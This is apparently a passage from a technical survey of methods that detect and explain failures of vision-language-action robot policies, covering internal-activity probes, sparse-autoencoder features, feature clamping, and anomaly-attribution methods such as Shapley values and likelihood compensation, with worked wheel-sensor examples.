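### Scores read from internal activity

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) plotted a VLA policy's internal activity during ten simulated tasks. Whatever the task, when a run was failing, its activity moved into the same region of the plot, which they call the "failure zone". One run entered this zone when the robot dropped a pot. They then trained a small network to turn the activity of the policy's last layer into a failure score. They compare this score with a conformal threshold that varies over the run. The score takes less than a millisecond to compute. On simulated tasks not used to train the detector, its average AUROC was 0.78.

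On a real arm, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper. In both cases, the operator sees a single number and has to look at the robot to find out which happened.

The training method is also flawed because it labels every step of a failed run as failing, including the normal steps before anything went wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* instead compares the most suspicious step of a failed run with the most suspicious step of a successful one. Its alarms come close to the moment that people marked as the start of the failure, so the operator can better tell when the failure began but still gets no reason for the alarm.

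### Progress as a named quantity

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, read out a quantity that an operator can understand, the share of the task that remains. They used a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activity $z_t$ in one layer. In a successful run of length $T$, the correct answer at time $t$ is $1 - t/T$, so nobody has to label anything by hand. The anomaly score compares the probe's reading with the share that should remain in a run of average length $\mu$:

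$$s_t = (w^\top z_t + b) - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe's reading at that point is 0.8, meaning 80% of the task remains, the score is the difference, 0.3, and the message could be "30% behind schedule". SAFE learns from failed runs, but this method needs only successful ones.

In simulation, the probe separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.91. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 64% of the failures by the end of the run. Results on a real arm depended on the task. When the researchers scored individual moments instead of whole runs, the AUROC was 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy but 0.26, worse than chance, for pouring coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the policy's activity. But each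 task had only 20 runs, and the bean task scored 0.84 when the probe had been trained on other tasks, so neither figure is reliable.

The probe may also measure what the camera shows more than what the policy is about to do. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the vision-language network π0.5 was built from, before any training on robot movements. In that comparison, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.88 on the original network and 0.93 on π0.5. And the alarm responds only to delay. *SAFE* describes robots that miss an object and carry on with the placing movement, and such a run might look on schedule.

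*Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (Jeong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) monitors three of the more than a thousand attention heads in a policy for robots that follow written directions through a building. An attention head weighs how strongly each image relates to each word. On a correct route, the attention of these three heads moves steadily along the directions as the robot advances, and it spreads out when the robot strays. An alarm based on this pattern detected 44.6% of deviations, with a false-positive rate of 11.7%. For the corridor robot, the alarm could mean that the view no longer matches one part of the directions, but an operator could not rely on it alone because it misses more than half of the deviations.

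### Why one neuron rarely has one meaning

Someone has to choose in advance which quantity a probe measures. A list of everything the policy represents would be more useful, but reading a layer's activations one by one does not produce that list. The policy represents more quantities than a layer has activations, so it stores them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers and stores three quantities in them:

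- "gripper closing" as $u_1 = (1, 0)$
- "arm descending" as $u_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$
- "bowl lifted" as $u_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$

If the first number is −0.5, the arm may be descending or the bowl may be lifted, so the number has no single meaning, although each direction has one.

A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions without using any labels. It is a small network that learns many more directions than the layer has numbers, and then rebuilds each list of numbers $x$ from a few of them:

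$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a learned direction of length 1, called a sparse feature, and $\alpha_i \ge 0$ measures how active it is. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active.

The penalty is necessary because many combinations can rebuild the same numbers. In the example, $x = (-1, 1.74)$ equals $2u_2$, but it also equals $u_1 + 3u_2 + u_3$, because the three directions add up to zero. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the activity adds up to 2 in the first and 5 in the second. The loss is therefore lower for the first, in which only the feature for the arm descending is active. Some versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the most active features.

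### Giving the features names

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used sparse features for both the alarm and its explanation. Their system, MIND, finds and names the features as follows:

1. It fits a sparse autoencoder to recorded runs, treating every token separately. For OpenVLA, the autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active at a time.
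2. The researchers fix a list of concepts before looking at any feature. Some are states, such as "bowl grasped", and others are decisions, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator records when each is true.
3. For each feature and concept, MIND computes precision, the share of the feature's activations during which the concept is true, and recall, the share of the concept's occurrences during which the feature is active.
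4. A feature gets a name if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05 and the feature has been active at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest recall becomes the name.
5. The researchers test the name on runs that played no part in choosing it. It has to meet the same limits again, in at least five runs.

On OpenVLA, features kept their names with new starting positions and on a task new to MIND. None of the single neurons, random directions or features of an untrained copy of the policy received a name. But the names are less stable than the features. When Ahmed and colleagues refitted the autoencoder from another random start, 81% to 83% of the named features reappeared, but only 73% of those had the same name.

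Because the minimum recall is low, an active feature is much more informative than an inactive one. Suppose "gripper near the bowl" is true in 1,000 of 10,000 frames, and a feature is active in 100 frames, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.9 and its recall is 0.09, so it qualifies. When the feature is inactive, the gripper is still near the bowl in 910 of 9,900 frames, or 9.2%, which is barely below the 10% rate across all frames. Several features with the same name can make inactivity more informative, but only if they are active in different frames.

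### Testing a name by clamping

A feature can be active whenever the arm is about to move left and still have no effect on the movement. To test for an effect, Ahmed and colleagues clamped the feature, holding it fixed at 1.5 times the highest value seen during fitting while the simulated robot ran. They counted how many steps went in the named direction.

On OpenVLA, clamping a concept's feature worked for twelve of fourteen motion concepts, and the two exceptions were both downward movements. For the twelve, the share of steps in the named direction rose from 0–0.25 to 0.92–1.00. Clamping other features to the same multiple, or adding a random direction of the same size, raised that share by at most 0.08. On π0.5, the clamp had a strong effect in the wrong direction.

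| Policy and clamped feature | Direction counted | Share without clamp | Share with clamp | Share with other features clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, "move up" | Up | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| OpenVLA, "move down" | Down | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| π0.5, "move +x" | +x | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| π0.5, labelled "move −x" | +x | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The feature named "move +x" is active when π0.5 is about to move in that direction, but increasing its activity makes the arm move the opposite way. Probes trained with labels showed the same reversal, so Ahmed and colleagues attribute it to how π0.5 encodes its decisions. An engineer who suppressed this feature to stop an unwanted +x movement would probably make that movement more likely.

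### An alarm that splits into named parts

While the robot runs, MIND keeps five numbers for each named feature: whether it is active now, the fraction of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was active, and how often it has recently switched on or off. The alarm score is a weighted sum of these numbers, $s_t = w^\top z_t + w_0$. The weights come from a logistic model that Ahmed and colleagues trained to separate successful runs from the later part of failed ones. MIND raises an alarm when the score stays above its threshold for three frames.

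Because the score is a sum, its difference from the average successful frame splits exactly into parts:

$$s_t - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j} - \bar{z}_j)$$

If the feature "gripper closing next" has a weight of 4 and has been active in 60% of recent frames instead of the usual 10%, it adds $4 \times 0.5 = 2.0$ to the score. If "bowl grasped" has a weight of −3 and has been active in none of those frames instead of the usual 50%, it adds $-3 \times (-0.5) = 1.5$. MIND adds up the contributions of all features with the same name and lists the largest totals. A score that is not a plain sum needs a different attribution method.

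Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a gripper that closes before it reaches a bowl. An observer cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. If the feature for closing is active but the feature for "gripper near the bowl" is not, MIND reports that the policy closed the gripper too early. If both were active while the gripper was still short of the bowl, a misjudged position would be the better explanation. But the first explanation relies on a feature being inactive, which may be weak evidence.

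An actual OpenVLA failure was less clear-cut than this example. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30% of the evidence for the alarm, and no feature for a grasped bowl was ever active. But the largest part, 32%, came from features that were inactive during the failure but are active in every ordinary frame, and their inactivity would mean little to an operator.

### How well the named alarm works

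MIND, which uses only named features, was nearly as accurate in detection as a monitor that used the policy's full activity. On one set of OpenVLA tasks, both had an AUROC of 1.00. On the other two sets, MIND scored 0.89 and 0.92, and the full-activity monitor scored 0.91 and 0.92.

On π0.5 in simulation, MIND had an AUROC of 0.991 and full activity had 0.988, which is within the margin of error. MIND raised false alarms in 3% of 88 successful runs, compared with 6% for full activity, a difference of two or three runs. However, the 0.991 came from a version of the monitor based on decision trees, not the weighted sum, so the exact split into named parts does not apply to MIND's best-known result.

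In the physical tests, a robot arm tried to put a pot and its lid on a stove in one task and to stack cups in another. It failed 11 of 19 stove attempts and 14 of 22 cup attempts. MIND's main monitor had an AUROC of 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on the cup task, and both margins of error included chance. The full-activity monitor performed about as poorly. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these results to the operator stopping each failing attempt after about two seconds, which left little of the failure to detect.

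They also tried other versions of the monitor. The best one for the stove task caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm in eight successful attempts. But they chose it from several versions because it did best on those same attempts, so it may do worse on new ones.

The explanations were much less accurate than the alarms. A language model turned each record of active features into a short note. Its answers about events such as the grasp matched the record 85% to 89% of the time on OpenVLA, but it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 failures. A fixed rule applied to the same record was right for 16, so the wording was not the main problem. On the real stove task, the failure named in the note was correct in 3 of the 8 cases the researchers could check. Features for holding the lid had been briefly active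 in attempts where the hand never grasped it.

An operator could therefore use the alarm to stop the arm, but should check the recording before accepting the stated type of failure. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors in failure type to the list of concepts, which omits some of the stages that distinguish one type from another.

### Warnings before the point of no return

An early alarm is useful only if the task can still succeed. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured this on 500 simulated OpenVLA runs, of which 51.6% succeeded. At chosen moments in a failed run, they restored the simulator's saved state and let the policy continue four times with some randomness. The point of no return is the earliest of these moments from which the estimated chance of success stays at or below 10%, which means that all four continuations failed at that moment and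 at each later one tested.

The estimate is rough, because a state with a true success rate of 25% would produce four failures in a row about a third of the time ($0.75^4 = 0.32$). The estimate also measures only whether this policy can recover. A person could still pick up a dropped pot when the policy has no chance of doing so.

Rogers and colleagues trained a predictor on sparse features averaged over the last 40 steps. Before the point of no return, it separated later failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71. Raising the alarm threshold reduced both false alarms and useful warnings.

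| Alarm when predicted failure probability reaches | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures with an alarm before the point of no return | Typical lead time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

None of these settings would suit an operator who supervises several robots. The lowest threshold interrupts most successful runs, and the highest fails to catch two thirds of the failures early enough for the policy to recover.

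Much of the predictor's accuracy may also come from recognising the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of runs that involved putting a book in a caddy but only 12% of those that involved putting two moka pots on a stove. The ten success rates that Rogers and colleagues list imply that a predictor given only the task would have an AUROC of about 0.70 over the 500 runs. This figure is not directly comparable with the result of the test before the point of no return, which used a smaller selection of runs. A fair test would still need to compare failures and successes within the same task.

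The same problem affects the features they associate with failure. For each feature, they took the 30 runs in which it was most active. Feature 480 is the most convincing, because its 30 runs came from four different tasks and 29 of them failed. It was active while the arm stayed almost still next to its target. Features 850, 35 and 467 also had 29 failures each, but all their runs came from the moka-pot task, where about 26 of any 30 runs would fail anyway.

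Rogers and colleagues also had a vision-language model describe what happened when a feature became more active. A second model then used each description to predict the feature's activity in new clips. The descriptions had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 when the researchers swapped in descriptions of other features. Feature 850's description, an open gripper approaching a pot, scored 0.42, while a description of another feature scored 0.95 on the same clips. Rogers and colleagues therefore treat each description as a hypothesis. They suggest that some features, such as feature 480, described as a stalled approach to a moka pot, may point to a cause of the failure. They regard others, such as feature 132, which is active while the arm puts the book in the caddy, only as markers of the outcome.

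### General or memorised features

A feature is useful in an alarm only if it means the same thing in new situations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found features that represent movements and the meaning of a scene, but also features that represent particular memorised training episodes. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann's team classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in two hundred on OpenVLA. Swann's team also found that training a policy further on a small dataset increases memorisation, while larger datasets favour general features.

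Ahmed and colleagues argue that the method produced this result. The earlier autoencoders used the average of all the tokens in a frame. If "gripper closing next" is active at only one of 300 tokens, averaging reduces it to 1/300 of its strength. People also named the earlier features by inspecting examples, without testing the names on new runs.

But MIND's results do not show that most features are general. On OpenVLA, at most 59 of 16,384 features (0.4%) kept their names from new starting positions. On π0.5, the monitor used 4,425 named features, about 12% of the total. These are minimum figures for the number of general features, since features outside the list of concepts may be general too. The two groups are also defined differently. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses a third definition, sorting features with a classifier trained on hand-checked examples, using measures such as how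 many episodes a feature appears in.

The two findings are therefore compatible, since most features may be memorised while enough general ones exist to build an alarm. Treating tokens separately may not always help. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders and found that whether averaging across tokens helps depends on the policy's design. MIND's names have also passed only a limited test of generality, since the new OpenVLA task came from the same simulated family as the training tasks.

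### What clamping shows about a failure

Clamping shows that a feature can change the robot's movement. MIND's clamping tests took place only in simulation, but Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed a physical arm's behaviour by adjusting internal directions related to speed and direction of movement.

Even a successful clamp does not show that the feature caused a particular failure. Ahmed and colleagues raised features above any value seen during fitting, and a much lower value in an ordinary run might have little effect. They also clamped only decisions, but the early-closing explanation also depends on a state, "gripper near the bowl".

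Clamping a feature can also fail to show what it represents. Grant and colleagues point out that if an object always stood in the same place during training, a feature for the object is also a feature for the place. Clamping that feature would send the arm to the same place whether it represents the object or the location. They instead copy the policy's activity from one task into another scene and check whether the arm goes to the object or to its old position.

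The sparse features may also leave out the activity that mattered. On one set of OpenVLA tasks, they did not account for about a fifth of the variation in the policy's activity. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by replacing a layer's activity with its reconstruction and measuring how often the robot still succeeds. If the success rate falls sharply, the features have left out something the policy needs.

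To test the early-closing explanation directly, an engineer could restore the simulator to a moment in the failed run before the gripper closed, hold the closing feature at zero for a few steps, and run several continuations with and without this change. If the robot grasped the bowl more often with the change, the feature's activity contributed to the failure. Rogers and colleagues already restore and continue runs this way to measure recoverability, but they do not change any features.

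This test would still not find a cause outside the policy. If dirt on the camera hid the edge of the bowl, the feature for "gripper near the bowl" might stay inactive and the gripper might close too early. Delaying the closure could make that run succeed, and "early closure decision" would accurately describe what happened inside the policy. But an operator who took that label as the full explanation might retrain the policy when the camera only needed cleaning.

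## Dividing an anomaly score among the variables behind it

MIND's alarm score can be split into named parts because it is a plain sum. Many other scores also contain products of variables, and arithmetic does not determine how to divide a product between its variables. Attribution, which means dividing an anomaly score among the variables that contributed to it, therefore requires choosing a rule for these products, and different rules can give very different results for the same alarm.

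### Three divisions of one score

Take the corridor robot's two wheel-speed residuals again, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9. This time the left wheel turns 3 units faster than predicted and the right wheel 1 unit faster. For two variables, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$D^2 = \frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 2\rho\, x_1 x_2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{9 + 1 - 5.4}{0.19} = 24.2$$

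If the residuals follow a bell curve, a healthy robot produces a score this high about once in 180,000 readings, so the alarm is justified.

Direct decomposition splits the product term, −5.4, equally between the wheels:

$$\text{left} = \frac{9 - 2.7}{0.19} = 33.2, \qquad \text{right} = \frac{1 - 2.7}{0.19} = -8.9$$

The shares add up to the score. The right wheel has a negative share because it also ran fast, which makes a fast left wheel less strange. The right wheel was still off from the value of about 2.7 expected with the left wheel at 3, though an operator could easily take its negative share to mean that it is fine.

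Another method corrects one reading at a time. It replaces that reading with the value that minimizes the score, keeps the other fixed, and measures how far the score falls. With the right wheel at 1, the best value for the left is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, which lowers the score by 23.2, to 1. With the left wheel at 3, the best value for the right is 2.7, which lowers the score by 15.2, to 9. The two falls add up to 38.4, more than the whole score, because both corrections remove much of the same conflict between the readings. A remaining score of 1 is ordinary, but 9 means that the left wheel is three standard deviations from its mean, which is rare in itself. So if only one reading is wrong, it is more likely to be the left one.

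Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The players join one at a time, each gets credit for the change on joining, and the credits are averaged over every possible order. For $n$ variables, the share of variable $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is the set of variables that have already joined, and the characteristic function $v(S)$ is the score when only those variables are known. A score needs a value for every variable, so somebody has to decide what to put in place of the absent ones. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, proposed setting them to the values that minimise the score $e$:

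$$v(S) = \min_{y\,:\,y_S = x_S} e(y)$$

The score can then be high only because of the known variables. In the example, $v$ is 0 with no wheel known, 9 with only the left, 1 with only the right, and 24.2 with both. If the left wheel is added first, it contributes 9 and the right wheel contributes 15.2. If the right wheel is added first, it contributes 1 and the left wheel contributes 23.2. The averages over the two orders are 16.1 for the left wheel and 8.1 for the right.

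| Method | Left wheel | Right wheel | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct decomposition | 33.2 | −8.9 | 24.2 | How does the formula divide if the wheels split their product equally? |
| Correcting one reading | 23.2 | 15.2 | 38.4 | How far would the score fall if only this reading changed? |
| Shapley, absent variables minimise the score | 16.1 | 8.1 | 24.2 | How much does this reading add, averaged over every order? |

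### The value that stands in for a missing reading

Shapley values depend on what replaces the absent variables, so the term covers more than one method. A common replacement is the training average, which is 0 here. The score is then 47.4 with only the left wheel known and 5.3 with only the right. Averaging each wheel's contribution over the two possible orders gives 33.2 for the left and −8.9 for the right, the same as direct decomposition. The choice of replacement therefore accounts for the whole difference between the first and last rows of the table.

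Replacing a variable with its average works poorly when variables are correlated. It can pair a left wheel at 3 with a right wheel at 0, which is more unusual than the combination that raised the alarm. The calculation then explains the anomaly by comparing it with a worse one that never happened. Averaging over training data that match the known variables avoids such combinations. But Takeishi and Kawahara point out that this can assign part of the score to a variable that has no effect on it, because that variable is correlated with one that does. This method also requires an estimate of how variables behave together during an anomaly, which normal training data can't supply.

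Minimising the score needs neither a fixed stand-in nor stored training data, but it needs a lot of computing. The 52 body measurements of the two-armed robots have about 4.5 quadrillion subsets, each with its own minimum. Takeishi and Kawahara therefore use two shortcuts:

1. They solve the minimisation only for the empty set and for each variable alone, which makes 53 problems for 52 variables. For a larger set, the stand-ins are averages of these solutions.
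2. They estimate the shares from a random sample of subsets, about 2,150 for 52 variables.

They also add a small penalty for moving the absent variables far from their observed values, because a neural network's score can have many low points and a distant one gives little information about the present situation.

With the left wheel known, averaging changes the stand-in for the right wheel from 2.7 to 1.35, halfway between 2.7 and the empty-set value of 0. Without the penalty, averaging raises the left wheel's share in the example from 16.1 to 20.4 and lowers the right wheel's from 8.1 to 3.8. The left wheel still ranks first, but the approximation removes more than half of the right wheel's share. An operator display should therefore not present these shares as precise percentages.

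### How blame spreads to healthy variables

Suppose both wheels turn exactly as predicted, but a fault in the left wheel's counter makes it read 3 units too high. The residuals are 3 and 0, and the score is 47.4. Correcting the left residual to 0 lowers the score to 0. Changing the right residual to 2.7 lowers it by 38.4, to 9, although nothing is wrong with that wheel. Engineers who monitor chemical plants and other industrial processes call this spread of blame to correlated variables the smearing effect. The healthy wheel receives $\rho^2$ times as much blame as the faulty one, which is 81% here and would be 25% at a correlation of 0.5.

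Shapley values computed with stand-in values that minimise the score also spread the score across both wheels, giving 28.2 to the faulty wheel and 19.2 to the healthy one. Direct decomposition correctly gives them 47.4 and 0, but only because the healthy wheel's reading happens to be at its mean.

Smearing also affects detectors that compress the readings and reconstruct them. As Takeishi and Kawahara note, a healthy variable can have a large reconstruction error when a variable it normally follows is anomalous. ODiSAR ranks variables by errors of this kind. Suppose a network compresses the two wheel residuals into their average. It reconstructs 3 and 0 as 1.5 and 1.5, so both wheels have an error of 1.5 and the errors don't show which is faulty. Redundant sensors help identify the faulty wheel. With four correlated wheels and one faulty counter, the residuals 3, 0, 0 and 0 average 0.75,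 and the squared error of the faulty wheel is nine times that of each healthy one.

When there are two variables of equal spread, all three methods in the table rank the reading further from its mean first, but their rankings can differ when there are three variables. For example, the third variable could be the ground speed that the robot calculates from its laser scans, which has a correlation of 0.9 with each wheel's reading. If the robot is moving 2 units faster than predicted, and both wheel readings reflect this but the laser speed is stuck at the predicted value, the laser's residual is 0 and the score is 28.6.

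| Reading | Residual | Direct decomposition | Correcting one reading | Shapley, minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left wheel | 2 | 14.3 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Right wheel | 2 | 14.3 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Ground speed from laser | 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 13.8 |

Direct decomposition assigns none of the anomaly score to the faulty sensor. It multiplies each variable's share by that variable's own residual, which is always zero for a sensor stuck at a normal value. The other two methods rank the faulty sensor first because its value conflicts with two readings that agree with each other.

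But two wheels slipping on a wet floor would produce the same three residuals, and then only the laser reading of the robot's speed would be right. Correcting one reading at a time favours the explanation with a single wrong reading. An engineer could also correct both wheels together, which removes the entire score, but could not tell from the numbers alone whether the floor is wet.

### Likelihood compensation

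Some monitors predict a single quantity $y$ from several inputs $x$, and the engineer wants to know which inputs could explain a bad prediction. Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, answered this by looking for the smallest change to the inputs that would make the observed $y$ normal. They needed only the ability to run the prediction function $f$, not its internal workings or its training data. The change $\delta$ minimises

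$$\frac{[\,y - f(x+\delta)\,]^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \delta_i^2 + \nu \sum_i |\delta_i|$$

The first term measures the remaining prediction error relative to the prediction's usual variance $\sigma^2$. The other two terms penalise large changes, and $\lambda$ and $\nu$ set the strength of the penalties. On a graph of $f$, the usual residual is the vertical distance from the observation to the curve, and $\delta$ is the horizontal distance.

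Suppose a monitor predicts the left wheel's residual from the right's, using $f(x) = 0.9x$. The right wheel is at 1, so the predicted value for the left is 0.9, but its actual value is 3. If the penalties are negligible, $0.9\,(1+\delta) = 3$ and $\delta$ is 2.33. The message could be "the left wheel's speed would be normal if the right wheel were 2.33 units faster". This is easier to use than a share of a score because it gives a direction and an amount in the variable's own units.

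However, the method can attribute an anomaly only to the inputs, and here the fault is more likely in the left wheel, which is the output. Idé and colleagues designed the method for cases in which the output is roughly reliable, such as the measured energy use of a building. Any sensor on a robot may be faulty, so an engineer would need a second model with the left wheel as an input and the right wheel as the output. With that model, the method would lower the left wheel's reading by 1.89, a smaller correction than 2.33.

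The penalties also determine how blame is divided among inputs. Suppose the prediction is the average of two wheel speeds and needs to rise by 1. Raising both speeds by 1 would do this, and so would raising either one by 2. These changes have the same sum of absolute values, so with the $\nu$ penalty alone, the program may pick a wheel arbitrarily. The $\lambda$ penalty favours raising both speeds. Idé and colleagues use both penalties for this reason. But if only one wheel is at fault, splitting the correction equally also blames the healthy one.

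The method can also find one correction for a whole group of observations, such as 24 hourly readings from a building. For the corridor robot, a single correction for a whole patrol would suit a constant sensor error, but it would average out a five-second wheel slip.

### What the deviation-agnostic theorem covers

Idé and Abe (2023) proved in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* that several popular methods for explaining anomalies are deviation-agnostic, meaning that the shares they assign to variables do not depend on the observed output $y$. Such a method gives the same explanation whether the prediction was far too high, far too low or exactly right.

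The proof for Shapley values is short. The deviation is $f(x) - y$, and the calculation adds inputs one at a time while $y$ stays at its observed value. Every step takes the difference between two deviations, so $y$ cancels. In the wheel example, the only input is the right wheel, and its share is

$$[f(1) - y] - [\text{average of } f - y] = 0.9 - 0 = 0.9$$

for any $y$. The next table shows what happens if the right wheel stays at 1 and the left wheel's reading changes.

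| Left wheel's reading, $y$ | Error, $y - f(x)$ | Shapley value of $f(x) - y$ | Likelihood compensation | Shapley value of $(y - f(x))^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.33 | −5.4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −1.6 |
| −1.2 | −2.1 | 0.9 | −2.33 | 2.2 |

The theorems cover Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME, each applied to the prediction $f$ and to the signed deviation $f - y$. Integrated gradients add up the slope of $f$ along a line from a reference input to the observed one. LIME fits a linear model to $f$ around the observed input. Subtracting a constant $y$ changes neither the slope of $f$ nor the slope of that linear model.

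Attributing the score itself escapes the theorem when the score is not linear in $y$. The last column of the table shows this for the squared error, with absent inputs averaged over the training data. Expanding the square gives

$$\phi_i\bigl[(y-f)^2\bigr] = \phi_i[f^2] - 2y\,\phi_i[f]$$

so the share depends on $y$ whenever the input's ordinary Shapley value is not zero. The signs are sensible too. When the left wheel is at 3, the right wheel's fast reading moves the prediction towards the observation and reduces the error. When the left wheel is at −1.2, the same reading moves the prediction away and increases the error. Takeishi and Kawahara's method attributes the score and has no separate output, so the theorem does not apply to it. Idé and Abe's more general claim, that Shapley values are not designed to explain anomalies, is therefore too broad for methods of that kind. But escaping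 the theorem does not prevent smearing.

Idé and Abe demonstrated the problem with two test points that had the same inputs, one above a wavy surface and the other equally far below it. Of the methods they compared, only likelihood compensation gave different answers for the two points.

In practice, this mostly affects the sign of each variable's score. Idé and Abe compared the methods on the five strongest outliers in each of three public datasets. Shapley values and likelihood compensation had an agreement score of 0.67 to 0.80 on which variables belonged in the top quarter, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their signs matched for 65% to 86% of variables. For one Boston district with unusually low home prices, likelihood compensation indicated that the homes had too many rooms for their price. LIME instead gave the number of rooms a positive weight because more rooms generally mean a higher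 price, which does not explain why this district was unusual. The datasets do not identify which variables were responsible for the outliers, so the comparison measures agreement between methods, not accuracy.

Shapley values also varied with the data used to calculate them. When Idé and Abe repeated the calculation for another district with ten random samples of 100 training cases, the variation in the share for the number of rooms was larger than the share itself. An engineer who has only a short log of normal driving should repeat the calculation on random samples from it before trusting a ranking of the variables.

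### Replacing one sensor's history

A newer method changes one sensor's recent readings and runs the detector again. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Khosravinia, Gama and Veloso, 2026) describes a detector that forecasts each variable mainly from the past values of a few others. A separate program chooses those others by testing, on normal data, which variables' past values help to predict each variable. The anomaly score $A$ is high when observations are improbable under the forecasts.

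To explain an alarm, input clamping replaces the whole recent history of sensor $s$ with its median from training and recalculates the score:

$$\Delta_s = A_{\text{with } s \text{ clamped}} - A_{\text{original}}$$

A large negative $\Delta_s$ means the alarm depends heavily on that sensor's history. The method is easy to explain to an operator, but the median is a fixed replacement value and has the same weakness as the training average. In the wheel example, clamping the left wheel's current reading to 0 would lower the score by 18.9, but clamping the right wheel's would raise it by 23.2, because 3 and 0 conflict more than 3 and 1 do.

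The actual method clamps only past readings and leaves the latest observation unchanged. A sensor that has just failed still has a normal history, so clamping it should have little effect at first. The attribution also depends on which links between variables the program keeps. For one set of servers with 38 variables, it kept only 35 links, so at least three variables influenced no other forecast through the main part of the model. Clamping those variables can affect the score only through a side path with a weight of about 2%. Khosravinia and colleagues found that deleting a quarter of the links at random lowered the detector's F1 by four to six percentage points. They did not repeat the attribution test with the damaged graph, but the attribution rankings would probably get worse too.

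They warn that clamping may not correspond to a physical intervention. It shows how the detector reacts to a different input, but not what would have happened if the sensor or machine had behaved differently. If the corridor robot's left wheel had really turned at its normal speed, the robot's heading, the load on the right motor and the laser scans would all have changed too, but clamping leaves them as they were.

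### How often the top variable is right

Testing attribution requires anomalies whose responsible variable is known. Takeishi and Kawahara created them by changing one randomly chosen variable in normal cases from six public datasets, usually by one to two standard deviations. They repeated this 100 times for each combination of dataset and explanation method, using four detectors. They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, in which a ranking counts 1 if the changed variable comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

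This measure only sets limits on the share of trials in which the right variable came first. If the average is $m$, that share is between $2m - 1$ and $m$, since each miss counts for at most 1/2. The table shows results for two detectors, a mixture of bell curves and a neural network that feeds into such a mixture. The simple method scores each variable separately and ignores correlations.

| Dataset and detector | Variables | Simple method | Shapley, minimising | Right variable first (Shapley) |
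|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules, mixture | 166 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 90–95% |
| Thyroid patients, mixture | 6 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 80–90% |
| Heart recordings, mixture | 274 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 16–58% |
| Network attacks, mixture | 10 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 12–56% |
| Heart recordings, neural network and mixture | 274 | – | 0.04 | 0–4% |

Their method was best or tied for best in 12 of the 24 combinations of dataset and detector. It clearly beat the simple method on the molecules but clearly lost to it on the network attacks. On the heart recordings with the neural network, it scored 0.04, close to the 0.02 expected from random guessing. No method in this test is reliable enough to use without checking it on the robot's own detector. Takeishi and Kawahara suggest combining several methods.

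They acknowledge that the test also suits methods that ignore correlations, because each change was independent of the other variables. On a robot, a worn wheel would affect several readings at once.

Khosravinia and colleagues used real anomalies from two sets of twelve computer servers, one with 19 variables per server and the other with 38. Their main measure is the share of labelled variables that appear among the same number of top-ranked variables. If two variables are labelled, for example, it is the share of those two that rank in the top two.

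| Method | 19 variables | 38 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Input clamping | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Ranking by each variable's own forecast error | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Best of eight earlier detectors | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Worst of eight earlier detectors | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Even the best method therefore missed about two in five labelled variables. When the list was 1.5 times as long, clamping found 71% and 68% of them. If more than one variable is labelled, these figures differ from how often the top-ranked variable is correct. An operator would also not know how long the list should be. Clamping's lead over the simpler ranking is about three percentage points, and the results include no margin of error.

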